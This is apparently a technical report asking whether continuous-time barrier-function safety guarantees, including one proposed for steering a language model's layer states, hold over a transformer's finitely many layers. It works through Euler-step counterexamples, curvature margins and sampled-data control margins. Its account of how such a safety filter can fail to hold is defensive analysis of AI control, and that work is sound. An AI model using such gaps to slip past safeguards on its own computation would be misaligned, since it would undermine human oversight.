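# Do continuous-time barrier guarantees hold for a transformer with finitely many layers?

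## What does a barrier guarantee promise, and how can a layer be read as a time step?

Control theory is the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, such as cars, robots and power grids. One of its standard safety tools is the barrier function, which assigns each state of the system a number that is zero or positive exactly when that state is safe. With a suitable barrier function, an engineer can prove that a system that starts safe stays safe, without predicting its path. The usual proofs assume that the system moves continuously.

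Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, proved a barrier theorem for a continuous-time model of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. An actual transformer instead passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each of which changes the state in a single jump. Jiang, Cyr and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers*, give the depth of early models as around 6 to 24 layers and that of GPT-3 as 96. Whether a guarantee for continuous motion covers a few dozen jumps depends on what exactly is guaranteed and on how a jump can stand for a stretch of motion.

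### The barrier condition

The state $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a car following another, the list might hold its speed and the gap to the car in front. In continuous time, the state obeys a differential equation, $dx/dt = F(x)$, where the vector field $F$ gives the state's rate of change at each point.

The designer picks a function $h$, and with it a safe set:

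$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

The function $h$ is 0 on the boundary of the set and negative outside it. For the car, $h$ could be the gap minus a following distance that grows with speed. The set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as forward invariance.

Checking this directly would mean solving the differential equation from every safe starting point. A barrier function avoids the work, because the chain rule gives the rate of change of $h$ from the current state alone:

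$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \nabla h(x) \cdot F(x).$$

Nagumo showed in the 1940s that the safe set is forward invariant exactly when this rate is at least zero at every point of the boundary, provided the gradient $\nabla h$ does not vanish there. This condition is sufficient for analysing a system that runs by itself, but it is awkward for designing a controller, since a rule that applies only at the boundary tends to produce abrupt, chattering corrections. Earlier barrier methods instead required $dh/dt \ge 0$ throughout the set, so a car travelling at a steady speed with a hundred-metre gap could never let the gap shrink to ninety metres.

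The condition now in general use sits between the two. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, adopted

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. This is the barrier condition. Deep inside the safe set $h$ may fall quickly, and the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as the state nears the boundary. The most common choice, according to *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026), is linear. The condition then reads $dh/dt \ge -\alpha h$, with $\alpha$ a positive constant.

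In the linear case the safety proof takes one line. Multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t} h\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h\right) \ge 0.$$

So $e^{\alpha t}h$ never decreases, which means that $h(x(t)) \ge e^{-\alpha t}\, h(x(0))$. If $h$ starts at or above zero, it stays there.

*Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation* (Kamaldar, 2026) gives a short proof by contradiction for a general $\alpha$. Suppose $h$ is negative at some time $t_1$. Because $h$ changes continuously, there is a last time $t_0$ before $t_1$ at which it equals 0, and it is negative from then until $t_1$. But wherever $h$ is negative, $-\alpha(h)$ is positive, so the barrier condition forces $h$ to rise. Then $h$ rises from 0 after $t_0$ and cannot be negative at $t_1$, which is a contradiction. This argument needs the condition to hold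 outside the safe set as well as inside, but it needs no assumption about the gradient at the boundary. It also relies on the trajectory being continuous, so that it can leave the safe set only through $h = 0$, and on the condition holding at every instant of the crossing.

Both proofs are cases of the comparison principle, which replaces a complicated system with a one-dimensional one, $dz/dt = \eta(z)$, that starts no higher than $h$ and changes no faster. Panja and Platzer (2026), in *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, require $\eta$ to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any given point the change in its output is at most some fixed multiple of the change in its input. The smallest such multiple is the Lipschitz constant. Without such a bound, the comparison equation can have several solutions from the same starting point, and the inequality between $h$ and $z$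 can fail.

One of their worked examples uses the unit disc, with $h = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$. A slightly simpler flow on the same disc is enough to see the condition at work:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}h\,x_1 - x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}h\,x_2 + x_1.$$

A point inside the disc, other than the centre, circles the origin while drifting outward. Its $h$ always decreases, so this flow fails the older rule. The derivative is $dh/dt = -h + h^2$, which is never below $-h$, so the barrier condition holds with $\alpha = 1$ at every point of the plane. The point approaches the circle but never crosses it. If it starts at $h = 0.75$, the exponential bound guarantees $h \ge 0.037$ at time 3, when the true value is about 0.13.

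### Adding a controller

Most systems of interest have something an operator or a program can adjust, such as the throttle and brake of the car. Suppose this control input $u$ enters the equation linearly, $dx/dt = F(x) + B(x)u$, and comes from a set $U$ of allowed values. Then $h$ is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region considered,

$$\max_{u \in U}\; \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(F(x) + B(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)).$$

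In words, there is always an allowed input that meets the barrier condition. Any controller that always picks such an input, and is Lipschitz continuous in the state, makes the safe set forward invariant. Such a controller is usually built as a safety filter, which replaces another controller's command with the nearest one that meets the condition. Because the condition is a linear inequality in $u$, finding that command is a small optimization problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

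If noise or a modelling error pushes the state slightly outside the safe set, the same inequality also makes $h$ rise back toward zero, as Ames and colleagues point out in their 2019 overview.

The guarantee depends on having a valid $h$. Designers often build the filter from a candidate $h$ before anyone has checked that a suitable input exists at every state, and Panja and Platzer wrote their proof rules to supply that check. The theorem also doesn't establish whether $h \ge 0$ is the right meaning of "safe", which designers must judge when they choose $h$.

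### One transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation) and represents each token by a vector. The state $x$ is now the collection of these vectors, one per position in the text. Each layer adds an update to the state and passes on the result. Practitioners call this running sum the residual stream.

A layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions. In the standard computation, as Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, set it out, three weight matrices turn the vector at each position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query vector, measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. The softmax function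 converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is a weighted average of the values:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

In a text-generating model, the sums include only position $i$ and the positions before it. Real layers also compute several of these averages, called heads, in parallel and combine the results.

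The second addition comes from a feed-forward block (MLP, for multilayer perceptron), a small network that acts on each position separately. Ahead of both blocks sits layer normalization (LN), which shifts and rescales the vector at each position so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then applies a learned scale and offset. In the pre-norm arrangement, normalization acts only on what a block takes in and leaves the residual stream itself alone. The original post-norm arrangement instead normalizes the state after each addition. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, write the pre-norm layer in a form that, with an index $l$ for the layer, becomes

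$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{LN}(x_l)) + \mathrm{MLP}_l\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{LN}(x_l)))\big).$$

The attention term appears twice because the feed-forward block receives the stream after attention has added to it. Everything to the right of the first $x_l$ is the layer update, $g_l(x_l)$, so the layer can be written as $x_{l+1} = x_l + g_l(x_l)$.

### Depth as time

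The simplest recipe for solving a differential equation on a computer has the same shape. The forward Euler method takes the velocity at the current state and follows it in a straight line for a short time $\tau$, the step size:

$$x(t + \tau) \approx x(t) + \tau F(t, x(t)).$$

If $\tau = 1$ and $F$ at depth $l$ is the layer update $g_l$, then the Euler step is the layer. Jiang and colleagues give 1 as the step size of standard transformers, as do Lauga, Chaumette and colleagues (2025) in *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers*. Reading a layer as an Euler step goes back to 2017 work on residual networks, an earlier architecture with the same additive form.

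The identity is algebraically exact, but it holds for any map $L$ from a space to itself. Since $L(x) = x + (L(x) - x)$, every such map is an Euler step of size 1 for the vector field $L(x) - x$. The identity therefore doesn't show that the field's trajectory stays close to the layers' outputs, and *IIET* (2025) attributes significant truncation error to the first-order reading.

The model also specifies only part of the differential equation. Each layer has its own weights, so the field changes with depth, and a network with $N$ layers specifies it at only $N$ depths. We have to choose the field between those depths, for instance by holding each layer's weights constant until the next layer or by interpolating between them.

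Even at a single depth there is more than one candidate. The reading above puts the whole layer update into $F$, including the feed-forward block's dependence on what attention has just added. Bethencourt de León and Holm instead attach the step size to each of the two additions separately. With $a$ for attention and $m$ for the feed-forward block, each including its normalization, the layer becomes

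$$x + \tau a(x) + \tau m\big(x + \tau a(x)\big) = x + \tau\big(a(x) + m(x)\big) + O(\tau^2).$$

The vector field is now $a(x) + m(x)$, with both blocks acting on the same state, the form Silvestre and colleagues also use. This field is easier to analyse, but the layer now matches an Euler step only up to an error that shrinks like $\tau^2$, and at the real model's step size of 1 that error need not be small. A barrier proof for one field does not automatically hold for the other.

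Some authors write the step as $1/N$ so that the whole network spans one unit of time. This doesn't change the model or make the discretization any finer. The trained weights fix the layer update $g = \tau F$, so a smaller $\tau$ only means a larger $F$. For example, Chen and colleagues experiment on a version of the open model Qwen3 with 28 layers. Changing $\tau$ from $1$ to $1/28$ in that model multiplies both the vector field $F$ and the rate $dh/dt$ by 28. A linear barrier condition that held with $\alpha = 0.1$ then holds with $\alpha = 2.8$. The product $\alpha\tau$ is still 0.1, so the requirement on the layer update, $\nabla h \cdot g \ge -\alpha\tau h$, is unchanged. The product of $\tau$ and the Lipschitz constant of $F$ also stays the same. A measure of how coarse the steps are therefore has to use products like these rather than $\tau$ alone.

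### Two clocks

A "time" step in a language model can mean one layer or one token. A single forward pass has $N$ layer steps and one token step. At the end of the pass, the model uses the vector at the last position to predict the next token, appends that token to the text, and starts a new pass on the longer input.

Barrier methods exist for both the layer clock and the token clock. Silvestre and colleagues work on the layer clock and contrast their approach with CBF-LLM, an earlier method that filters the next-token probabilities, if necessary, after the model has computed them. Token time is already discrete, so describing it doesn't require a differential equation. The problem with continuous time arises on the layer clock, which is the subject of this report. A guarantee on that clock covers one forward pass. The next pass begins from a new initial state, which must also lie in the safe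 set for the theorem to apply.

The question can now take an exact form. Let a transformer have $N$ layers and step size $\tau$, and let $F$ be a vector field that reproduces every layer, $\tau F(t_l, x) = g_l(x)$ at depth $t_l = l\tau$, with the effect of any controller included. Suppose the barrier condition holds for the differential equation,

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot F(t, x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)) \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ and every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } N\tau,$$

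and suppose the initial state is safe, $h(x_0) \ge 0$. With $F$ regular enough for the proofs above, the continuous trajectory then keeps $h \ge 0$ all the way through. The model computes $x_{l+1} = x_l + \tau F(t_l, x_l)$ instead. Is $h(x_l)$ still at least 0 after each of the layers, for $l = 1, \dots, N$?

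## Why can a condition that holds in continuous time fail over finite steps?

A transformer's layer states can leave the safe set even when the barrier condition holds at every state and every depth. Counterexamples are easy to construct, and Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) make the same remark in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* about physical systems whose controllers update only at fixed times. A straight step can cut across a curved boundary, or a step toward the boundary can be long enough to overshoot it. One inequality covers both failures and gives the margin that prevents them. Calculations without a named source are elementary and were made for this text.

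### A straight step from a curved boundary

Take the unit disc, with $h = 1 - |x|^2$, and let the state rotate about the centre:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1.$$

The velocity is always at right angles to $x$, so $\nabla h \cdot F = -2x \cdot F = 0$. In continuous time, $h$ therefore stays constant and every point keeps moving around the circle it started on.

An Euler step instead follows the velocity along the tangent. The state and the displacement are perpendicular, with lengths $|x|$ and $\tau|x|$, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

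$$|x_{l+1}|^2 = (1 + \tau^2)\,|x_l|^2.$$

*Invariance Preserving Discretization Methods of Dynamical Systems* (Horváth, Song and Terlaky, 2016) uses this example to show that a forward Euler step of any positive size from the boundary of the disc lands outside the disc.

With 32 layers and $\tau = 1/32$, the stack multiplies $|x|^2$ by $(1 + 1/1024)^{32} \approx 1.032$, so a state that starts on the circle ends with $h \approx -0.032$. With $\tau = 1$, $|x|^2$ doubles at every layer and grows by a factor of more than four billion over 32 layers. The second stack also covers 32 times as much time, but even over a single unit of time, $|x|^2$ doubles with the larger step and grows by only 3.2% with the smaller one. Over a time $T$ the factor is $(1+\tau^2)^{T/\tau}$, which is close to $e^{T\tau}$ when $\tau$ is small. Halving the step therefore roughly halves the excess growth, but some excess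 remains at any step size.

Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, derive the Euler method by expanding the solution in powers of the step size and dropping every term after the linear one. For the rotation, the first dropped term is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2 x$, which points toward the centre and would have bent the path to keep the state on its circle.

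This counterexample is incomplete because the rotation meets the barrier condition only on the disc, since outside it the condition requires $h$ to rise. The drifting flow from the previous section avoids this problem because it meets the condition with $\alpha = 1$ on the whole plane. On the circle, where $h = 0$, that flow is the same rotation, so an Euler step from there also leaves the disc. Euler steps can leave the disc even from well inside it. From $h = 0.75$ with $\tau = 1$, they give $h \approx 0.28$ and then $h \approx -0.66$, while the continuous trajectory has $h \approx 0.52$ and $0.29$ at the same times.

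### A step that is too long for the gain

The constant $\alpha$ in the linear barrier condition is a gain: it sets how fast $h$ may fall for a given distance from the boundary. Suppose $h$ falls exactly as fast as the condition allows, $dh/dt = -\alpha h$. The solution $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$ stays positive, but an Euler step keeps the initial rate for the whole step:

$$h_{l+1} = (1 - \alpha\tau)\,h_l.$$

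This is negative when $\alpha\tau$ exceeds 1. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\tau = 1$, a state at $h = 1$ moves to $h = -0.5$ in one step, while the continuous solution reaches 0.22. When $\alpha\tau$ is between 1 and 2, $h$ changes sign at every step as its magnitude shrinks. Above 2, its magnitude grows.

The same failure occurs on a line with $h = x$, so it does not depend on curvature. It disappears when $\alpha\tau \le 1$, whereas the rotation fails at every step size. Discrete-time barrier theory includes this threshold. One method of Breeden and colleagues starts from the requirement (in the sign convention used here) that $h_{k+1} - h_k \ge -\gamma h_k$ with $0 < \gamma \le 1$, where $\gamma$ equals $\alpha\tau$.

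For a nonlinear $\alpha$, the limit becomes $\tau\alpha(h) \le h$ for every value that $h$ takes on the safe set, and some useful choices of $\alpha$ cannot meet it. *Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and Castro da Silva, 2026) plans robot paths with a generative model and steers the model's internal code toward safer paths. It uses $\alpha(h) = \kappa h^{\rho}$ for positive $h$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which brings an unsafe state back to safety in finite time. Near zero, $h^\rho$ is far larger than $h$, so the limit fails wherever $0 < h < (\kappa\tau)^{1/(1-\rho)}$, however small the step. With $\kappa = 1$, $\rho = 1/2$ and $\tau = 0.1$, it fails for $0 < h < 0.01$, and the worst step the condition allows lands at $h = -0.0025$ even if $h$ has no curvature. The paper proves forward invariance for the continuous flow but uses Euler steps in practice. The gap is small in this case,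 and a second stage of the planner corrects the path afterwards.

Engineers commonly run a continuous-time filter in discrete time to guarantee safety approximately, as *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) describes. One hazard the paper identifies is that the filter can be momentarily inactive in some states. A bad input then passes through unchanged, and the next step may come too late to correct it.

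### The inequality for one step

Suppose that the gradient of $h$ is Lipschitz with constant $M$, so that $|\nabla h(y) - \nabla h(x)| \le M|y - x|$. The constant limits how sharply $h$ can curve. *Convex Optimization* (2014) calls a function with this property smooth, with $M$ as its smoothness constant. For a displacement $v$, the change in $h$ is the integral of its slope along the straight segment:

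$$h(x+v) = h(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla h(x + sv)\cdot v \, ds.$$

At a fraction $s$ of the way, the gradient has changed by at most $Ms|v|$, so the integrand is at least $\nabla h(x)\cdot v - Ms|v|^2$. Integrating over $s$ gives

$$h(x+v) \ge h(x) + \nabla h(x)\cdot v - \frac{M}{2}|v|^2.$$

This is a standard bound. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) states its mirror image, an upper bound for any smooth function, convex or not. With $v = \tau F$ it becomes a statement about one layer:

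$$h(x + \tau F) \ge h(x) + \tau\,\nabla h \cdot F - \frac{M}{2}\tau^2|F|^2.$$

The last term is the most that curvature can cost in one step. To pay for it in advance, strengthen the barrier condition to

$$\nabla h \cdot F \ge -\alpha h + \frac{M\tau}{2}|F|^2.$$

Substituting this into the line above cancels the curvature terms and leaves $h(x_{l+1}) \ge (1 - \alpha\tau)\,h(x_l)$. If $\alpha\tau \le 1$, a safe state always leads to a safe state. Applying this bound across all $N$ layers gives $h(x_N) \ge (1-\alpha\tau)^N h(x_0)$, the discrete counterpart of the exponential bound in continuous time.

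Multiplying the strengthened condition by $\tau$ puts it in terms of the layer update:

$$\nabla h \cdot g \ge -\alpha\tau h + \frac{M}{2}|g|^2.$$

As with the original condition, rescaling depth changes nothing, so how much the margin restricts a real model depends on the size of its layer updates.

The inequality also gives a limit on the step for a field that has some reserve. If $\nabla h \cdot F \ge -\alpha h + m$ and $|F| \le V$ on the safe set, then every step with

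$$\tau \le \min\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha},\; \frac{2m}{MV^2}\right\}$$

keeps the state safe. Breeden and colleagues prove a limit with the same two parts for a system that moves continuously while its controller holds each input, with a bound on the second derivative of $h$ in place of $MV^2$.

Even without any margin, the continuous-time condition limits how far the layers can stray. Let $G$ be the largest size of a layer update, and suppose that the original condition also holds in a band outside the safe set, with $\alpha\tau \le 1$. Then

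$$h(x_{l+1}) \ge (1-\alpha\tau)\,h(x_l) - \frac{M}{2}G^2,$$

and the states never fall below $h = -MG^2/(2\alpha\tau)$, provided the band reaches that far. For the drifting flow with $\tau = 1/32$, this floor is about $-0.032$. The Euler steps actually settle at about $-0.031$. For some purposes a slightly larger safe set is good enough, and the designer can shrink the original set by that amount beforehand. At $\tau = 1$ the same flow drifts toward $h = -2$, a circle with $|x|^2 = 3$, and shrinking a unit disc by that much leaves nothing.

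The margin makes a controller's optimization problem harder than it is in continuous time. Because $F$ includes the control input $u$, the $|F|^2$ term in the margin is quadratic in $u$, so the safety filter's constraint is quadratic instead of linear. The set of allowed inputs is still convex, so the problem remains tractable.

### Repairing the rotation

The rotation has no reserve at all, since $\nabla h \cdot F = 0$. Adding an inward pull $-cx$ supplies some:

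$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_2 - cx_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1 - cx_2.$$

Now $\nabla h \cdot F = 2c|x|^2$ and $|F|^2 = (1 + c^2)|x|^2$. The gradient $-2x$ has Lipschitz constant $M = 2$. On the boundary, the strengthened condition is therefore

$$2c \ge \tau(1 + c^2).$$

If the inequality holds on the boundary, it holds throughout the disc, because both sides scale with $|x|^2$ and the term $-\alpha h$ only makes the requirement easier inside. For the disc, the one-step inequality is an exact equation, so a pull that fails this test lets the state leave the disc. Solving for $c$ gives a smallest and a largest pull, $(1 \mp \sqrt{1-\tau^2})/\tau$.

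| Step size $\tau$ | Growth of $\lvert x\rvert^2$ over one unit of time, no pull | Smallest $c$ that works | Largest $c$ that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 3.2% | 0.016 | 64.0 |
| 1/8 | 13% | 0.063 | 15.9 |
| 1/2 | 56% | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| above 1 | more than 100% per step | none | none |

For small steps, a weak inward pull of roughly $c = \tau/2$ is enough to keep the state in the disc. At $\tau = 1$ only $c = 1$ works, and the step then sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(-x_2, x_1)$, an exact quarter turn. When $\tau > 1$, no inward pull is enough. The sideways part of the step has length $\tau|x|$ regardless of the pull, so a state on the boundary lands outside the disc even if the pull cancels its original position entirely.

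Designers of neural networks have used this repair for years to keep networks stable. *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proposes layers with antisymmetric weight matrices, whose eigenvalues are imaginary, so that the underlying differential equation neither amplifies nor damps the signal. Because the layers are forward Euler steps, the design adds a small damping term to stabilize them. *Long Range Propagation on Continuous-Time Dynamic Graphs* (2024) does the same for a network that processes changing graphs, by subtracting a small constant from the diagonal of a weight matrix, and notes that the differential equation then loses some signal over time. However, the damping can be too small to work. For a rotation at angular speed $\omega$, the pull $c$ must satisfy $2c \ge \tau(\omega^2 + c^2)$, so it has to be at least about $\tau\omega^2/2$, and no pull works once $\tau\omega$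 exceeds 1. A constant chosen without regard to the fastest rotation in the network may therefore be too small.

Another option is to switch to the backward Euler method, which uses the velocity at the end of the step. For the rotation, it divides $|x|^2$ by $1 + \tau^2$ instead of multiplying by it. Horváth and colleagues prove that this method keeps a linear system inside any ellipsoid that is invariant in continuous time, at every step size. But the end state appears on both sides of the equation, so the computer has to solve for it. A standard transformer layer computes its update from the state that comes in, so it is a forward step.

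A model's layers could also rotate the state exactly, with no leak. *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems* (2025) relates the true rate $\lambda$ of a linear system to the rate $\hat\lambda$ we would infer by treating its exact steps as Euler steps: $e^{\lambda\tau} = 1 + \hat\lambda\tau$. For an exact rotation at unit speed, $\lambda = i$, and the real part of $\hat\lambda$ is $(\cos\tau - 1)/\tau$. At $\tau = 1/32$ that is $-0.0156$, an inward pull of almost exactly the size in the table. So when we define $F$ as $g/\tau$, the field of layers that preserve the disc already includes this pull, and a field that is purely tangential at the boundary is evidence of a leak.

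### Barriers with flat boundaries

Let $h(x) = a\cdot x + b$, so that the boundary is a flat surface. The gradient is the constant vector $a$, so $M = 0$ and the curvature margin vanishes. A layer changes $h$ by exactly $\tau\,a\cdot F$, however large the update is. The original barrier condition together with $\alpha\tau \le 1$ is then enough to keep every layer state safe. With $\alpha = 1/\tau$ the condition is also necessary, because $\nabla h \cdot F \ge -h/\tau$ is equivalent to $h(x + \tau F) \ge 0$.

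The same argument works for a polyhedron, a region bounded by several flat barriers. If each face's $h$ meets its condition at the current state, the next state is on the safe side of every face. Horváth and colleagues show that when a linear system leaves a polyhedron invariant in continuous time, forward Euler also leaves it invariant for some positive step size. For the rotation, no positive step size keeps every point of the disc inside the disc.

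Even when the safe set has flat faces, the gain still limits the step size. On the interval from $-1$ to $1$ with $F = -kx$, a step sends $x$ to $(1 - k\tau)x$, which is guaranteed to stay in the interval only if $\tau \le 2/k$. The smallest $\alpha$ that satisfies the barrier conditions for both end-points throughout the interval is $k/2$, so $\alpha\tau \le 1$ gives the same limit. For bounded polyhedra in higher dimensions, Horváth, Song and Terlaky compute the largest safe forward Euler step by solving a finite number of linear optimization problems (*Steplength Thresholds for Invariance Preserving of Discretization Methods of Dynamical Systems*, 2014).

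Curvature in the other direction is harmless too. If the task is to stay outside the disc, with $h = |x|^2 - 1$, then $h(x+v)$ is at least $h(x) + \nabla h \cdot v$, and a straight step along the tangent moves the state further into safety. The inequality holds for any convex $h$. The margin is needed when the boundary bends around the safe set, as the circle does when the state has to stay inside it.

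For a transformer, $h$ has to be linear in the residual stream itself to get this benefit. A score linear in the normalized state is generally nonlinear in the stream, because normalization divides by a quantity that depends on the stream.

### Where the condition has to hold

The one-step inequality contains the Lipschitz constant of $\nabla h$ but not that of $F$, although bounds on discretization error usually depend on how fast the vector field varies. The layer adds exactly $\tau F(t_l, x_l)$ to the state, so values of $F$ at other points or between layers don't affect the next state. No Lipschitz constant of $F$ is therefore needed if the strengthened condition holds at the layer states. The Lipschitz bound on $\nabla h$, however, must hold along the whole straight segment between consecutive layer states.

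It matters a great deal, then, what someone has actually proved. Suppose the proof covers only the continuous trajectory, with no condition at the states that the layers visit. To transfer safety to the layers, we have to bound the distance between the two paths. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ and the acceleration along the trajectory is at most $K$, the standard bound after time $T$ is

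$$|x_l - x(T)| \le \frac{\tau K}{2\Lambda}\left(e^{\Lambda T} - 1\right), \qquad T = l\tau.$$

The exponent $\Lambda T$ equals the number of layers times the Lipschitz constant of one layer update. With 32 layers and a constant of 1, $e^{\Lambda T}$ is about $8 \times 10^{13}$, so the bound is useless even though the paths may stay close.

A proof that covers all inputs may also need a Lipschitz constant. Nobody knows in advance which states a model will visit on a new input, so the proof has to establish the condition on a whole region. Checking a finite sample of points is enough only with a bound on how much $F$ can change between them, which a Lipschitz constant provides. Horváth and colleagues use a Lipschitz assumption this way for nonlinear systems on closed, bounded sets. They assume that from each point, all sufficiently short steps land strictly inside the set, and the Lipschitz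 bound lets them extend each point's step limit to its neighbours until one limit covers the whole set. A single input that the model has already processed doesn't require such a bound, because evaluating $h$ at each layer state shows whether that state is in the safe set.

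## What extra margin does sampled-data control theory require?

Sampled-data control theory gives explicit formulas for the extra margin needed when a computer controls a system in discrete steps. The size of the margin depends strongly on the method of proof. For one simple robot, four valid proofs give margins that differ by a factor of up to $10^{51}$. Part of the theory deals with a difficulty that transformers don't have, so we can't apply it to them unchanged.

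### The zero-order-hold problem

A digital controller measures the state at times $0, T, 2T$ and so on, where $T$ now stands for the sampling period. At each sample it computes an input and keeps that input constant until the next sample, a scheme known as a zero-order hold. The plant, meaning the physical system under control, keeps moving in the meantime:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x) + B(x)u_k \quad \text{for } kT \le t < (k+1)T.$$

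Write $r(x,u) = \nabla h(x)\cdot(F(x) + B(x)u)$ for the rate at which $h$ changes at state $x$ under input $u$. A safety filter that runs only at the samples can guarantee $r(x_k,u_k) \ge -\alpha(h(x_k))$. A moment later the state has moved but the input has not, and the inequality may fail. Breeden and colleagues therefore strengthen the condition at each sample. With $h \ge 0$ as the safe side, it becomes

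$$r(x_k,u_k) \ge -\alpha(h(x_k)) + \nu(T,x_k).$$

The added term $\nu$ is the controller margin. It is global if one worst-case value applies to the whole safe set, and local if the filter recomputes it at each state.

A larger margin requires stronger inputs and can keep trajectories out of part of the safe set. Where $\alpha(h) = \nu$, the filter prevents $h$ from falling. Closer to the boundary, it forces $h$ to rise even though the state is still safe. The physical margin $\delta$ is the largest value of $h$ at which the right-hand side reaches zero, so trajectories may be unable to enter the strip between $h = 0$ and $h = \delta$.

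### Keeping the barrier condition true between samples

One way to choose $\nu$ is to ensure that the original barrier condition, $q(x) = r(x,u_k) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$, remains true throughout the hold. If $q$ changes by at most $l_1$ per unit of distance, and the state moves at most a distance $D$ before the next sample, then $q$ can fall by at most $l_1 D$. Setting $\nu = l_1 D$ is therefore enough, because $q$ starts at $\nu$ or higher.

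The constant $l_1$ equals $l_2 + l_\alpha$. The constant $l_2$ bounds how fast $r$ varies with the state. It is the Lipschitz constant of $\nabla h\cdot F$ plus the largest input size times the Lipschitz constant of $\nabla h\cdot B$. The constant $l_\alpha$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\alpha(h(x))$.

That leaves the distance $D$. Shaw Cortez, Oetomo and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Mechanical Systems*, wanted a robot hand to manipulate an object without dropping it, and bounded the distance by an exponential. In Breeden and colleagues' restatement, their margin is

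$$\nu_0 = \frac{l_1\Delta}{l_2}\left(e^{l_2T} - 1\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the top speed, the largest value of $|F(x) + B(x)u|$ over safe states and allowed inputs.

*Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (Niu, Zhang and Clark, 2021) derives such an exponential. At the sampling instant, the state's speed is at most $\Delta$. As the state moves away, its velocity changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of distance, where $\Lambda$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. After time $t$, its distance $D$ from the sampled state is therefore at most $(\Delta/\Lambda)(e^{\Lambda t} - 1)$, the solution of $dD/dt = \Delta + \Lambda D$ with $D(0) = 0$.

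But $\Delta$ already limits the speed everywhere in the safe set, so the state cannot travel further than $T\Delta$ in one period. With this simpler bound, Breeden and colleagues obtain

$$\nu_1 = l_1T\Delta.$$

The exponential margin is always the larger one, whichever constant is in the exponent, because $(e^{cT}-1)/c$ exceeds $T$ for every positive $c$. It is useful only when the speed is known at the sample and no bound on it is available elsewhere.

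Even $\nu_1$ multiplies worst cases that may never occur together, such as the top speed and the steepest change in $q$. The reachable-set margin computes the worst change directly:

$$\nu_2(T,x) = \sup_{z,\,u}\;\big[r(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) - r(z,u) - \alpha(h(z))\big].$$

Here $u$ ranges over the allowed inputs and $z$ over the states that the plant can reach from $x$ within one period under any of them. The idea builds on *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, in which Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) enforce the barrier condition over the whole reachable set. They note that checking only the states reachable under the chosen input would be less cautious but would make the constraint nonlinear in that input.

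These bounds assume exact state measurements. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) allows for a measurement error of size up to $\epsilon$ and an outside disturbance. The distance bound then becomes $\epsilon$ plus a term proportional to $T$. Faster sampling shrinks only the second term.

### A smaller margin from the second derivative

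Safety only requires $h \ge 0$. Whether the barrier condition itself holds halfway through a period is irrelevant, and the last method of Breeden and colleagues takes advantage of this. It fixes the gain at $\alpha(h) = \gamma h/T$ with $0 < \gamma \le 1$. Let $\eta(T,x)$ be the largest value of $-d^2h/dt^2$ over the reachable states and allowed inputs, or zero if that value is negative. In other words, $\eta$ is the strongest downward acceleration of $h$ during the period. The margin is

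$$\nu_3 = \frac{T}{2}\,\eta.$$

The proof follows $h$ through a single period. Let $s$ be the time since the sample. The rate of change of $h$ starts at $r(x_k,u_k)$ and falls by at most $\eta s$, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge r(x_k,u_k) - \eta s.$$

Integrating from the sample onward gives

$$h(x(kT+s)) \ge h(x_k) + s\,r(x_k,u_k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta s^2.$$

At the sample, the filter has made sure that $r(x_k,u_k) \ge -\gamma h(x_k)/T + T\eta/2$. Substituting this and collecting terms, we get

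$$h(x(kT+s)) \ge \left(1 - \frac{\gamma s}{T}\right)h(x_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta\,s\,(T-s).$$

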